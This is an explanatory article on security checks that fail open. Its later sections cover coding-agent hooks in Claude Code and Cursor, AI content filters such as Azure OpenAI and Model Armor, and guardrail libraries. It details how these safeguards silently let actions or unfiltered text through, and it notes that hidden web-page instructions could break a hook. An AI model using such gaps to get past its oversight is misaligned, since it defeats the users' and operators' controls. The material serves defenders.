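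An attacker may be able to cause such a fault rather than wait for one. Stripe's experience suggests that a large enough flood of requests can do this, and the attacker's guesses could be part of that flood.

If this limiter fails closed, nobody can log in with a code while the counter is down, and an attacker who can overload Redis can lock everyone out. But people who have already logged in can usually carry on, so the damage is much smaller than if a limiter in front of the whole service refused every request.

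### A local limit as a fallback

A server that loses the shared count can still count the requests it receives itself. This version falls back to a lower limit in the server's own memory:

```python
def within_limit(user):
    try:
        return shared_count(user) <= 100
    except RedisError:
        log.warning("shared limit down, using local limit")
        return local_count(user) <= 30
```

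Kong, a gateway that companies put in front of their web services, works in a similar way. Kong's *Rate limiting strategies* explains that when a server loses its connection to Redis, it switches to local counters, so users can exceed the overall limit but still face a limit on each server. But Kong also has a setting, on by default, that lets requests through when a server cannot reach its data store, "effectively disabling the rate-limiting function". The two descriptions may apply to different versions or types of storage. An operator who relies on the local limit should test what happens when Redis is disconnected.

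The total that can get through is the local limit multiplied by the number of servers. In Kong's example, five servers share a limit of 100 requests a second. An equal share would be 20 each, but traffic never divides perfectly, so Kong suggests a local limit of 30. A user whose requests reach all five servers could then send 150 a second, which is usually acceptable if the aim is to prevent overload. The local limit also needs adjusting whenever the company adds or removes servers.

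Small limits are harder to divide among servers. If 20 servers split a limit of five code attempts a minute equally, each allows one attempt every four minutes, so a person who mistypes a code might have to wait. If each server instead allows the full five, an attacker who reaches all of them gets 1,000 guesses in ten minutes, a 0.1% chance of guessing the code. That is 20 times the normal risk, but a sixtieth of the risk with no limit.

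Kong recommends a load balancer that always sends the same user to the same server, which makes the local count nearly complete. To stop an attacker from guessing, the balancer would have to choose the server by the account under attack. If it chose by internet address, one with many addresses could still spread guesses across every server.

Local counts also disappear when a server restarts. NVD's *CVE-2026-74878 Detail* describes this flaw in the encryption tool openssl_encrypt, which counted attempts to enter login codes only in memory. Attackers could spread their guesses over several servers or start again after a restart. OSV's *GHSA-h45m-mgcp-q388* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10. That program had only a local count, whereas a local count used as a fallback has these weaknesses only while the shared count is down. Even so, the fallback usually starts from zero, so an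 attacker who has just used up the shared limit gets a fresh set of guesses.

For login codes, a site can often avoid the problem by storing the number of failed guesses in the same database as the code. The server must read that database to check a code, so if the database is down, no guess can succeed. Writing each failure there is slower than counting in Redis, but people enter codes far less often than programs send ordinary requests.

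## Where have permission checks been found granting access on an error?

Mistakes in the code between a permission check and the action it protects have let strangers past login pages and caused encryption software to accept forged signatures. Few checks are as closely tied to the action they protect as a count of failed guesses stored next to the login code. The check may depend on a login service or a user's editor while the action runs somewhere else.

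### Carrying on after a failed login

Apache Camel is a free Java framework for passing messages between a company's systems. Developers write routes, each a series of steps that Camel performs on a message. To restrict a route to people who have logged in, a developer can begin it with a step from Camel's OAuth component, which relies on a separate login service. (OAuth is the standard for such arrangements.)

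When a step finishes normally, Apache Camel moves on to the next one, so a login step has to stop the request explicitly if the login fails. From version 4.11.0, if the OAuth step could not establish that the caller had logged in, it returned normally, and Camel passed the request on to the protected part of the route. Apache describes the fault in its advisory on CVE-2026-80312, the vulnerability's public identifier.

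According to Apache, the fault affected ordinary requests and needed no special configuration, so an attacker did not have to wait for something to break. The description covers both logins that failed and logins that could not finish. The OAuth step therefore resembled the email assistant's permission check, which logged a refusal and then let the program send the email anyway.

Apache credits the discovery to Claude Security, apparently Anthropic's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, but does not explain how the tool found the fault. *Fail open* (Jack, 2026), an article for the security company Suriq, reports that Camel's maintainer later published a test that demonstrates the fault. A request without a valid credential gets the status code 200 (success) instead of 401 (not logged in).

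The corrected step stops the message and returns an error status whenever it cannot establish a login. Apache Camel's *Security* page rates the fault as high severity and lists 4.18.5, 4.22.1 and 4.23.0 as the fixed versions. Apache advises anyone who cannot upgrade to add a separate permission check after the OAuth step and to verify that the route stops on a failed login.

free5GC, open-source software for the core of a 5G phone network, had a similar fault. As GCVE records, the program replied to certain requests with error 404, "not found", but the function that sent the error kept running and returned the requested data as well. Anyone with access to the network's internal interface could read subscribers' identifiers without logging in. The project had no fix when the record appeared.

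NGINX JavaScript, an add-on for the NGINX web server, could let a request through even when an access check raised an uncaught exception. Operators write these checks in JavaScript. A check may need to read the body of a request, which arrives in pieces, so the server runs that part of the check once the data is there. According to Vuln Today, a website that summarizes vulnerabilities by MITRE category, if that part raised an exception before refusing the request, the server let the request through, because it blocked only requests that were explicitly refused. Only checks written this way were affected, but attackers could get past them without logging in.

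### OpenClaw installs a plugin after a failed scan

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, scans a plugin's files for security problems before installing it. In versions up to 2026.3.28, the installation went ahead even if the scan itself failed, according to GitHub's *GHSA-CWQ8-6F96-G3Q4* (2026).

The project started fixing this on 30 March 2026 and released the fix in version 2026.3.31. A post on the programming site DEV Community shows part of the new code. If the scan's status is "error", the code now blocks the installation and gives the failed scan as the reason.

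OpenClaw's maintainers rated the severity of this fault low, partly because the person installing the plugin could see that the scan had failed. They also pointed out that the operator still had to choose an untrusted plugin. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* gives the fault a medium score of 5.1 out of 10, and the DEV Community post gives it 8.8, on the grounds that a malicious plugin can run any code.

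Much of the disagreement is about how far a warning protects people. A careful operator would stop after a warning that the scan had failed. But someone who has already decided to install a plugin may dismiss it as a technical glitch, especially if the installation then succeeds. The plugin's author also controls the files that the scanner reads, so they may be able to make the scan fail on purpose.

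### gptme approves its own commands

gptme is an AI agent that can run shell commands and edit files on a user's computer. Users can connect it to an editor such as Zed, and gptme then requests approval through the editor before it takes an action of this kind. (Some other coding agents leave the decision to a hook, a script that the user writes.) In March 2026, Bob (2026), in *Fail-Closed*, described finding three places where gptme handled a failed request roughly like this:

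```python
try:
    answer = await editor.ask(action)
    return answer.allowed
except Exception as error:
    log.warning("no answer, allowing: %s", error)
    return True
```

The handler returned `True` if the editor took too long to reply, the connection dropped, or the reply made no sense. While the fault lasted, gptme could delete files or run any command without approval. A warning was logged each time, but the user probably noticed nothing odd, because an agent that has stopped requesting approval looks much like one that has had no reason to.

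Bob suggests that programmers write such handlers because they expect users to want the agent to keep working and assume the user is watching anyway. Bob disputes that assumption, arguing that people use agents, and set up approval systems for them, precisely because they do not watch every action.

The fix changed `True` to `False` in all three places. It also changed the test `test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows`, whose name now ends in `denies`. The old version required gptme to allow the action after an exception, so a programmer had at some point considered this case and chosen to grant permission.

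The agent still acts without approval in one case, when the user has not connected gptme to an editor and so no approval system exists. Bob kept this behaviour so that the fix would not disrupt people who use gptme this way. The code therefore has to distinguish an approval system that nobody set up from one that has stopped responding.

### Mistaking an outage for a setting

Bambuddy, a program for managing Bambu Lab 3D printers, lets its owner turn off the login requirement, so it has to look up the current setting. According to Vuln Today's summary, which lists the flaw under MITRE's CWE-636, the lookup code caught every exception and took any failure to mean that the owner had turned logins off. When the database was unavailable, anyone could access every protected part of the program.

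Such a database fault may last only seconds, and an attacker could cause one by flooding the login page. But a few seconds were enough to create an administrator account, which would still work after the database recovered. The attacker could also download a backup containing hashed passwords and the printers' access codes. Version 0.2.4.4 fixed the vulnerability.

The setup pages of Craft CMS, a system for building and running websites, have to work without a login because a new installation has no users yet. According to GCVE's database, in its list for MITRE's CWE-636, versions 5.0.0 to 5.10.12 treated a failed database connection as a sign that Craft had not been installed. During a database outage, a website that was already set up therefore opened its setup pages to the public.

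One of those pages accepts a name for the site and fills in the value of any setting the name refers to. An attacker who entered `${CRAFT_SECURITY_KEY}` as the name would receive the site's secret key in the reply, and could get database passwords the same way. The attacker needed a visitor's session from before the outage that was still valid, and could not use the flaw to cause the outage. Version 5.10.13 fixed the flaw.

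In both programs, the exception occurred in code that decided whether a login was necessary, before any code that checked the login. Programmers may not think of such code as part of the safety check. Checking whether the site is installed seems like routine setup, and "no" seems like a sensible answer when the database does not respond.

Moquette is a message broker, a server that relays messages between devices such as sensors. Its operators can name a piece of code that checks logins, but if Moquette could not load that code, for instance because the operator had misspelled its name, it started without the check. Since the broker accepts anonymous connections by default, anyone who could reach it could then read and send any message. Unlike a fault caused by a database outage, this one lasted until somebody noticed the mistake.

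Since version 0.18.1, Moquette does not start if it cannot load the code. This is one of the less disruptive ways to fail closed, because the person who made the mistake is probably still at the keyboard, and on a new installation no devices depend on the broker yet.

### OpenSSL counts −1 as "valid"

A much older case involved no exception at all. Many programs use the OpenSSL library for encrypted connections. Its language, C, has no exceptions, so a function reports an error through the number it returns. The OpenSSL function that checks digital signatures, `EVP_VerifyFinal`, returns 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one, and −1 if an error prevents it from finishing. Several parts of OpenSSL used the result in this way:

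```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(&context, signature, length, key)) {
    /* reject the signature */
}
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and C treats 0 as false and every other number as true. The program therefore rejected the signature only if the function returned 0. Because −1 counts as true, the program accepted any signature that it had failed to check.

A secure website uses a signature to prove its identity to a program that connects to it. An attacker who could intercept the connection could pose as the site by sending a signature so malformed that `EVP_VerifyFinal` returned −1. The attack worked only if the site's certificate used a DSA or ECDSA key. It did not work against sites with RSA keys, which were by far the most common type at the time.

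Google's security team reported the fault, CVE-2008-5077, and OpenSSL released a fix in January 2009. The new code tests whether the result is `<= 0`, which rejects both 0 and −1. Other projects had also misread the results of OpenSSL's signature functions, including BIND, which runs much of the internet's domain-name system, and the clock-setting program NTP. Each needed its own fix. When several projects make the same mistake with a function, its design is probably part of the cause. A function that returned only 1 or 0, with 0 for errors, would have made the shorter test safe.

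### How many cases do the databases hold?

Radical Notion, a website that tracks vulnerabilities, lists 69 CVEs under MITRE's CWE-636. Of these, 58 date from 2026, two from 2025, and nine from earlier years. The 2026 figure is still tiny compared with the tens of thousands of CVEs published each year.

Other databases give different totals. Vuln Today listed 53 CVEs under MITRE's category in late October 2026, and a Chinese-language database listed 55 in early November. GCVE has 129 records for the category, but these include GitHub advisories as well as CVEs, and GitHub has withdrawn at least one of the advisories as a duplicate. The timing is more consistent across databases. The Chinese-language database shows 30 new CVEs between 17 July and 5 November 2026, more than half of its total.

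A CVE's date shows when somebody reported the fault, which may be long after a programmer wrote it. Craft CMS received its CVE in September 2026, but the fault goes back to version 5.0.0, released in 2024. An increase from two to 58 in a year therefore does not mean that programmers wrote 29 times as many faulty handlers.

More people and tools are now looking for such faults. Apache credits Claude Security with finding at least four of the Camel vulnerabilities it published in 2026, and AI tools like this can read far more code than human reviewers can. OWASP also added error handling to its 2025 list of top risks, which may have led researchers to look for these faults and label them CWE-636. Nobody seems to have measured how much either contributed to the increase.

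The label also doesn't reliably show what went wrong. Apache's title for the Camel OAuth fault includes the words "Fail-Open", but Apache classified it as "Improper Authentication", so a count of CWE-636 records misses it. Apache applied the CWE-636 label to a different Camel fault, which Cosentino (2026) announced in July in *CVE-2026-53913*. Camel verified a caller's login token only while checking the caller's roles and permissions. If a route required none, which was the default, Camel accepted any value as a token because the verification never ran, not because it failed.

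GCVE's list even includes a flaw in HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, that lets an attacker crash the program by filling its memory, although a crashed Vault gives nobody access. Writers outside the databases also use the term loosely. Jack counts four faults in one week as controls that failed open, but one is a race condition, in which simultaneous login attempts go uncounted, and another is a missing permission check.

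Some faults never get a CVE. gptme's developers fixed theirs with an ordinary code change, and Bob's account mentions no CVE number. Faults in a company's private software are even less likely to appear in a public database.

Repeated entries for a few projects do not account for the recent growth. The 30 newest CVEs in the Chinese-language database cover 28 products, and only the mail server hMailServer and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code appear twice. Elsewhere, the records are more clustered. Three of eight consecutive records in GCVE's list concern OpenClaw, though one is the withdrawn duplicate. CVELogic, another database, has two entries under MITRE's label that open with the same description and concern a way to bypass the PIN screen on one motorcycle model. Such repeats matter because the list is so short that one thorough audit of a single project could noticeably change the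 yearly total.

Vuln Today rates 26 of its 53 CVEs as high or critical. None of them is in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Radical Notion's longer list contains one that is in the catalogue. This is only weak evidence that attackers rarely exploit such faults, because the victim of a silent failure may have nothing to report.

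## What happens when the script that guards a coding agent crashes?

Some users of coding agents write their own safety checks, and faults in these small scripts rarely appear in vulnerability databases. A typical script stops the agent from reading a private folder or sending unfinished code to a shared server. In the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, if the script crashes, the agent's command normally runs anyway. Both products have a setting that blocks the command instead, but it is off by default and doesn't catch every fault.

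### From a proposed command to an exit code

A coding agent combines an AI model with a host program. The model proposes a step, such as a shell command, and the host program carries it out. A hook is a user's script that the host program runs at a set moment, for example before each command. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic gives an example in which the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it:

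1. Claude Code looks for hooks that the user has registered for the moment before a tool runs. It skips those whose filters do not match. In this case one filter selects shell commands, and a second selects commands that start with `rm`.
2. Claude Code starts the user's script as a separate program and sends it a description of the command in JSON.
3. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command, prints a refusal, also in JSON, and ends.
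4. Claude Code reads the script's output and its exit code, blocks the command, and shows the model the reason.

A script can also refuse without printing any JSON, by ending with exit code 2. This Python hook refuses `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared server:

```python
import json, sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
command = event["tool_input"]["command"]
if "git push" in command:
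    print("Pushing is not allowed.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

For any other command, the script reaches its end and exits with code 0, which does not block the command. Claude Code then applies its usual permission rules, so it may still ask the user before running the command.

### Why a crash does not block the command

By convention, a program exits with code 0 when it succeeds and with some other number, most often 1, when it fails. In Claude Code and Cursor, 2 is the only exit code from a hook script that blocks an action. Both tools treat any other nonzero code as a failure of the hook itself and let the action go ahead. Cursor's *Hooks* describes this behaviour as "fail-open by default".

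Python exits with code 1 when no handler catches an exception. If the script above contained a misspelled variable name, it would crash on every command, and every command would still run, including `git push`. An uncaught exception in the email assistant stopped the email, but a hook runs in a separate program from the action it protects, so the exception ends only the hook. The host program receives only the exit code 1.

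The result can depend on the language the hook is written in. If the user mistypes the script's path, Python exits with code 2 because it cannot open the file, so Claude Code blocks every command and the user soon finds the mistake. Node, which runs JavaScript, exits with code 1, and Bash exits with 127, so the commands run.

suwa_nobu, in *Claude Code の守りのフックは、台本が壊れると黙って通す。2.1.295 の onFailure で止まった*, tested broken hooks in October 2026. The hook was supposed to stop Claude Code from writing a file called `danger.txt`. suwa_nobu broke it in three ways, by pointing to a script that did not exist, by making the script exit with code 1, and by making it sleep past its five-second time limit. Each fault got three runs on each of two versions of Claude Code, and the model wrote the file all 18 times. The intact hook stopped it every time.

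In these runs the model had only the file-writing tool, so it could not get around the hook with a shell command. suwa_nobu had also set Claude Code to accept file edits without asking, as people often do when they leave an agent to work alone. With the normal setting, a user would probably have seen a permission request and could still have refused it.

The model received only confirmation that it had created the file, and none of its 18 replies mentioned the hook. Claude Code printed no warning either, because suwa_nobu ran it in the mode meant for use by other programs. In an ordinary interactive session, it shows a one-line error notice. Here, the failures appeared only in the session's record. A fixed rule in the host program decided the outcome, and the results match Anthropic's documentation, so the small sample of 18 runs on one computer matters less than it would in a test of how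 a model behaves.

### Eleven hooks and a space in a path

A hook can also fail because of the name of the folder that holds it. Suppose Ana's project is in `/home/ana/my project`, and she registers this command as a hook:

```sh
$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/guard.sh
```

The shell replaces the variable with the project's path, then splits that path at the space. It tries to run a program called `/home/ana/my`, finds none, and exits with code 127. Claude Code treats that as a failed hook and runs the agent's command.

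Mercer, in *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, reports that this mistake disabled eleven hooks for a user who described it in issue 81458 of Claude Code's public bug tracker. In a single session the hooks missed 6,865 invocations, or about 624 each. Every attempt ended with code 127, and the tool calls went ahead. (Mercer is a pen name for a team at Aident, a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services.)

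The figure counts checks that did not happen. We can't tell from it how many of the agent's actions the hooks would have refused, which may have been none, but it shows how long such a fault can last. According to Mercer, a hook with this problem still appears in Claude Code's list of configured hooks, and the script works when the user runs it by hand.

Quotation marks around the script's path prevent the shell from splitting it. Anthropic prefers that the user add a list of arguments, even an empty one, to the hook's settings. Claude Code then starts the script directly, without a shell.

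### An invisible character on Windows

One Cursor user on Windows wanted to keep the agent out of `.claude`, the folder where Claude Code stores its files, because a faulty set of instructions there kept causing Cursor to abandon its work. The user wrote a hook to deny access and turned on `failClosed`, the setting that makes Cursor block an action if the hook fails. The agent still read the folder, using four different tools.

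The user then ran the script by hand on a sample description of a forbidden action, and it correctly rejected the action. The user concluded in the bug report, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, that Cursor had never started the hook. If Cursor had tried to start it and failed, `failClosed` should have blocked the agent.

In fact, the hook was running. A Cursor employee explained that on Windows, the JSON description reached the script with a byte order mark in front. Some Windows programs put this invisible character at the start of a text to identify its encoding, but JavaScript's `JSON.parse` throws an exception when it finds one. The script caught the exception and allowed the action. The user's manual test worked because the sample had no byte order mark.

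Another user had already found the cause. According to *On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, a log of the raw input showed that the hook ran for every agent, although helper agents had first appeared to bypass it. The hook received a complete description, with the byte order mark at the beginning. Cursor's staff traced the mark to PowerShell, the Windows shell that passed the description to the script.

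A hook with this fault might look like this:

```javascript
function check() {
  try {
    const event = JSON.parse(readFileSync(0, "utf8"));
    if (isForbidden(event)) return { permission: "deny" };
    return { permission: "allow" };
  } catch {
    return {};
  }
}
console.log(JSON.stringify(check()));
```

The `catch` block returns an empty object, which Cursor interprets as a decision not to block the action. A programmer might well write this to keep an unexpected input from crashing the script. On Windows, though, every input triggered the `catch` block, so the hook allowed everything. Cursor's staff found the same problem in the example in the company's documentation.

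The staff member who confirmed the bug also recommended `failClosed` for hooks that act as guards. This is good general advice, but it would not have helped with the script above. The setting applies when a hook crashes, takes too long or prints invalid JSON. This script exits normally and prints `{}`, which is valid JSON, so Cursor detects no failure. Without the `catch` block, the script would have crashed and `failClosed` would have blocked every command, which the user would have noticed within a minute.

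The workaround is to remove the mark before parsing the text:

```javascript
const raw = readFileSync(0, "utf8").replace(/^\uFEFF/, "");
```

The first user tried it, watched the hook block the agent, and was happy to let Cursor supervise work overnight. The line removes one cause of parsing errors, but if the `catch` block still allows the action, any other input the script cannot parse will get through as before.

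### Refusals that Cursor failed to read

A hook can work correctly and still have its refusal ignored. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report about Cursor 2.5.17, describes a Bash script that refused `git push`. To explain the refusal to the agent, the script copied the forbidden command into its JSON answer:

```
"agent_message": "Blocked command: $command"
```

This worked for a plain `git push`. It failed when the command also committed the agent's changes with a description, because that part contained quotation marks and line breaks. The first quotation mark ended the JSON string early, which made the whole answer invalid. Because the script had exited with code 0, Cursor ignored the invalid answer and let the push go ahead.

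An agent can trigger this without trying to evade the hook, since commands that save changes and then push them are routine. Someone who could influence the agent's commands, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, could also add a quotation mark on purpose. Cursor's staff agreed that allowing the action was the wrong default for security hooks.

The user solved this by building the answer with `jq`, which escapes special characters. Exiting with code 2 is simpler, because the refusal then doesn't depend on what the hook prints. According to Anthropic, code 2 blocks the action in Claude Code even if the hook also prints invalid JSON or a decision to allow.

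Cursor could also lose a valid refusal. In July 2026, *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* reported that very fast hooks sometimes had no effect in version 3.11.19 on Linux. When a hook printed its refusal and exited within moments, Cursor sometimes registered the exit before it had read all the output. It then treated the hook as successful with little or no output, and ran the command. This was more likely when the agent issued many commands at once. The user who reported the fault found it as far back as version 2.0.4.

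Cursor's staff suggested that hooks wait about 50 milliseconds before exiting, but said this was not reliable. They advised users not to depend on a hook alone to block risky commands until a fix was out, and recommended using Cursor's built-in controls to limit which commands run automatically.

### Locked out by a hook that fails closed

Users who choose to fail closed have also had problems. *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes a case from July 2026, in which a Mac user had a hook that checked every shell command, with `failClosed` on. Cursor hit an internal error before it could start the script and treated the error as a refusal, so the agent could not run any shell commands, though it could still edit files.

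The log from one window contained 163 of these errors. The user's script was not at fault. It finished in about a second at other times, and hooks from another company's plugin did not start during the failures either. Reloading the window fixed the problem temporarily, and sometimes it went away by itself after a few minutes.

The user could have ended the lockout by turning off the hooks, but refused because the hooks were there for safety. Other users might have turned them off in frustration and left them off long after the bug was fixed.

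The user argued that Cursor should retry after such an error, or report it as a fault that the user can fix, rather than count it as a refusal. Cursor's staff agreed and later fixed both causes of the error, but said that an internal failure to start a hook still counts as a refusal. Cursor could retry without failing open, since the command could wait until the hook had run. A distinct error message would also help, because a user who sees a refusal may look for a mistake in the hook's rules when reloading the window would fix the problem.

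Another lockout followed a change in how Cursor handled a hook's output. Some hooks returned `null` when they had no reason to block an action, and Cursor had always accepted this. In May 2026, according to *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, version 3.4.17 treated `null` as invalid and blocked the action. The user called Cursor unusable. Staff confirmed the bug and suggested returning `{}` instead, which the faulty Windows script had returned by accident.

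Bug reports probably understate the silent failures. Both Windows users found their fault only because they examined what the agent had done.

### The settings: failClosed and onFailure

Cursor has a `failClosed` option for each hook, which is `false` by default. Claude Code's equivalent is `onFailure`, which can be set to `"block"` or `"continue"`. It requires version 2.1.295 or later, which suwa_nobu dates to 8 October 2026. If `onFailure` is unset, a failed hook normally lets the action through. In suwa_nobu's test, `"block"` stopped the write in all nine runs with a broken hook.

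This is how a user might protect the `git push` hook in Claude Code:

```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/guard.py"],
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

The two settings cover much the same faults:

| What the hook does | Default | With `failClosed` or `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Crashes with code 1 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
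| Exceeds its time limit | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Prints invalid JSON and exits with code 0 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Catches its own error and prints a valid "allow" | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Never starts, because its filter does not match | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In the last two rows, the host program detects no error. A small mistake in a filter can stop it from matching the intended tools. For example, a Claude Code user might write `mcp__memory` to select every tool from a server called "memory". Anthropic warns that this matches no tools, because the filter needs `.*` at the end.

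Claude Code can also ignore a hook's refusal because it treats the hook's output as a JSON decision only if the output contains nothing else, and it does not count plain text as a failure. Suppose a programmer adds a line that prints "checking command" before the JSON refusal. If the script exits with code 0, Claude Code will treat all the output as plain text and ignore the refusal, even with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. A script that refuses by exiting with code 2 does not have this problem.

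On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell that comes with Git for Windows, Claude Code may block the action when a hook fails, even if the user has not set `onFailure`. Once the user installs Git for Windows, the action may go ahead when the same hook fails. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who relies on such a hook to set `onFailure` to `"block"`.

`onFailure` has no effect on hooks that Claude Code runs when the model is about to stop work. Exit code 2 from such a hook makes the model continue, and if a crash did the same, the model would have to keep working because of a script it cannot repair. `onFailure` also has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

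Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can write hooks as functions inside their program rather than as separate scripts. Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) shows that `onFailure: "block"` became available for these functions on 3 November. According to the documentation, a function that timed out already blocked the tool call, whereas a script that timed out let the call continue.

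Neither company has made blocking the general default, and there are practical reasons not to. Cursor's examples of hooks include formatting code and collecting usage statistics as well as blocking risky operations, and few people would want a broken formatter to stop the agent. Some Claude Code hooks use exit code 1 to give a warning while letting the action continue, and blocking by default would turn those warnings into refusals.

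Anyone who writes a hook as a guard therefore has to request blocking explicitly and make sure that errors in the script don't let the action through. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's permission system instead of a hook for rules that must always hold. Claude Code enforces those rules itself, so they don't depend on a user's script starting correctly.

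## How do content filters and AI judges let things through when they fail?

A content filter often runs on a different server from the program that uses it, sometimes at a different company, so checking each message requires a network request that can fail or time out. Other checks use a language model as the judge, and its output may be neither yes nor no. In both cases, many products let the message or action through by default.

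### Azure OpenAI can return unfiltered text

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, passes each prompt and reply through separate classification models that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and grade the severity of what they find. A customer's program can normally tell when the filter has blocked something. It receives error 400 for a blocked prompt. For a blocked reply, the `finish_reason` field, which records why the model stopped writing, contains `content_filter`.

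If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The program receives status code 200 (success), the model's text and an ordinary `finish_reason`. The only sign of trouble is an error object next to the text:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
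  }
}
```

Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. A program that checks only the status code and `finish_reason` cannot distinguish an unfiltered reply from one that passed the filter.

A program that checks for a filter error may still look in the wrong field. The current documentation calls the field `content_filter_results`, but the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* calls it `content_filter_result`. Three months later, henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, posted a response that contained both fields. The error was in `content_filter_result`, and `content_filter_results` held an empty object. A program written from the current documentation would have checked the empty object and found no error.

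henry_coding101 had noticed the problem while trying to block a Cantonese term for self-harm that the standard filter missed. A custom blocklist stopped the term in prompts, but the model could still use it in replies. The filter had returned normal results for the prompt and an error for the reply. Judging by the post's title, this happened every time, so it was probably not a brief outage. Nobody on the forum identified the cause.

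A more reliable test looks for evidence that the filter ran. According to Microsoft's older page, some versions of the service return a result for every category, even when the text is harmless. A program that uses one of them can insist on seeing those results:

```python
CATEGORIES = {"hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm"}

def filter_finished(choice):
    results = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
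    return CATEGORIES <= results.keys()
```

The last line is true only if all four categories are present. An error object, an empty object and a missing field all make it false, and the program can then withhold the text or check it some other way. With versions that omit results for harmless text, this function would reject every clean reply, which a developer would notice at once.

Most unfiltered replies are presumably harmless, since the filter would have passed most of them anyway. Microsoft also monitors the service separately for misuse, but the customer's program may already have shown an unfiltered reply to a user by the time anyone investigates.

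### Model Armor and Copilot Studio

Google takes a similar approach with Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses. Customers can connect it to Google's Gemini models, and the platform running the models then sends each prompt to Model Armor first. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened text. But if Model Armor isn't available in a region, the screening could be skipped for as long as the customer uses that region.

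Google handles configuration mistakes differently. If a customer has set Model Armor to block harmful content, the platform still reports problems such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. A request also fails if the customer's screening settings do not exist in the region that receives it. The distinction is sensible because a missing permission could otherwise leave screening off for months.

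Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool for AI applications, warns in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a successful response with no sign of blocking does not prove that the screening ran. The responses do not include results for individual filters, so Promptfoo recommends turning on Google's logs and counting skipped or failed screenings separately from clean ones. A program that calls Model Armor directly does receive these results, including whether each filter ran. Promptfoo treats a partial or failed run as indeterminate.

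Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, applies the same policy to actions. A company can connect an outside threat detection service that examines each tool call before the agent makes it. The service receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation and the proposed inputs to the tool, and has one second to respond. If it misses the deadline, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature.

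One second is a short time to analyse a conversation, so a busy service may often miss the deadline. An unchecked tool call can also do more harm than an unfiltered reply, because it may send a message or change a record.

For errors and late replies, an administrator can replace the default with "Block the query", according to Microsoft's setup guide for the preview version. But a note further down the guide says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and doesn't mention this setting. An administrator who relies on blocking should therefore test it with a slow reply.

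### When a crash counts as "not triggered"

Developers can also use a library to run filters inside their own program. OpenAI's Guardrails library replaces the code a program normally uses to call a model, and runs guardrails on the prompt and the reply. One guardrail may look for harmful content and another for phone numbers and email addresses. Each returns a result with a field called `tripwire_triggered`, which is true if the guardrail found a violation.

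If a guardrail fails to run, the library by default sets `tripwire_triggered` to `False` and continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. OpenAI gives the example of an invalid model name, which matters for guardrails that use a model to judge messages. If a developer mistypes the name, or the provider later withdraws the model, the guardrail will fail on every message and never report a violation.

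The library does keep a record of the failure. As OpenAI documents, each result also has a field called `execution_failed` and another that holds the original exception. Whether a program benefits depends on which fields its developer reads:

```python
# Lets the message through if a guardrail crashed
if any(r.tripwire_triggered for r in results):
    return "refused"

# Refuses if a guardrail found something or crashed
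if any(r.tripwire_triggered or r.execution_failed for r in results):
    return "refused"
```

A developer can also set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to make the library raise an exception when a guardrail crashes. OpenAI's sample program catches only `GuardrailTripwireTriggered`, the exception for a violation, so with this setting a crashed guardrail would end the program instead of letting the message through.

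A library from the security company Mend has the same setting, with the same default. Mend's *Error handling* lists bad configuration, missing dependencies and network errors among the faults that do not stop a request. Mend reasons that a failure to run is not a safety violation. This is true, but a crashed guardrail hasn't found the message to be clean either. The field `enforcement_triggered` is `False` both when the guardrail crashes and when it finds the message clean, and only `execution_failed` shows which happened.

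By default, Mend's library doesn't block real violations either. Mend's *Enforcement* explains that the library returns the results and leaves the application to act on them. Setting `suppress_enforcement=False` makes the library block violations, but not crashes. Blocking on crashes as well requires `raise_guardrail_errors=True`.

Both companies call the permissive default "fail-safe", as the lock trade does, and the strict alternative "fail-secure". In computer security, "fail-safe" usually means the opposite, so a developer used to that meaning might leave the default in place, thinking it blocks content when a check fails.

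### Why DefenseClaw and the Prisma AIRS hooks fail open

Cisco's DefenseClaw checks what coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do. Its hooks send each prompt or tool call to a gateway, a separate program that decides whether to allow it. Cisco distinguishes between a hook failing to reach a working gateway and a hook getting a reply it cannot use, such as invalid JSON or an answer with no decision. In both cases, the hook allows the action by default and prints a warning.

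Cisco's *Fail modes* explains why the hook allows actions when the gateway is down. If it blocked them, a routine restart of the gateway would disable the developer's tool, which Cisco considers worse than a brief gap in monitoring.

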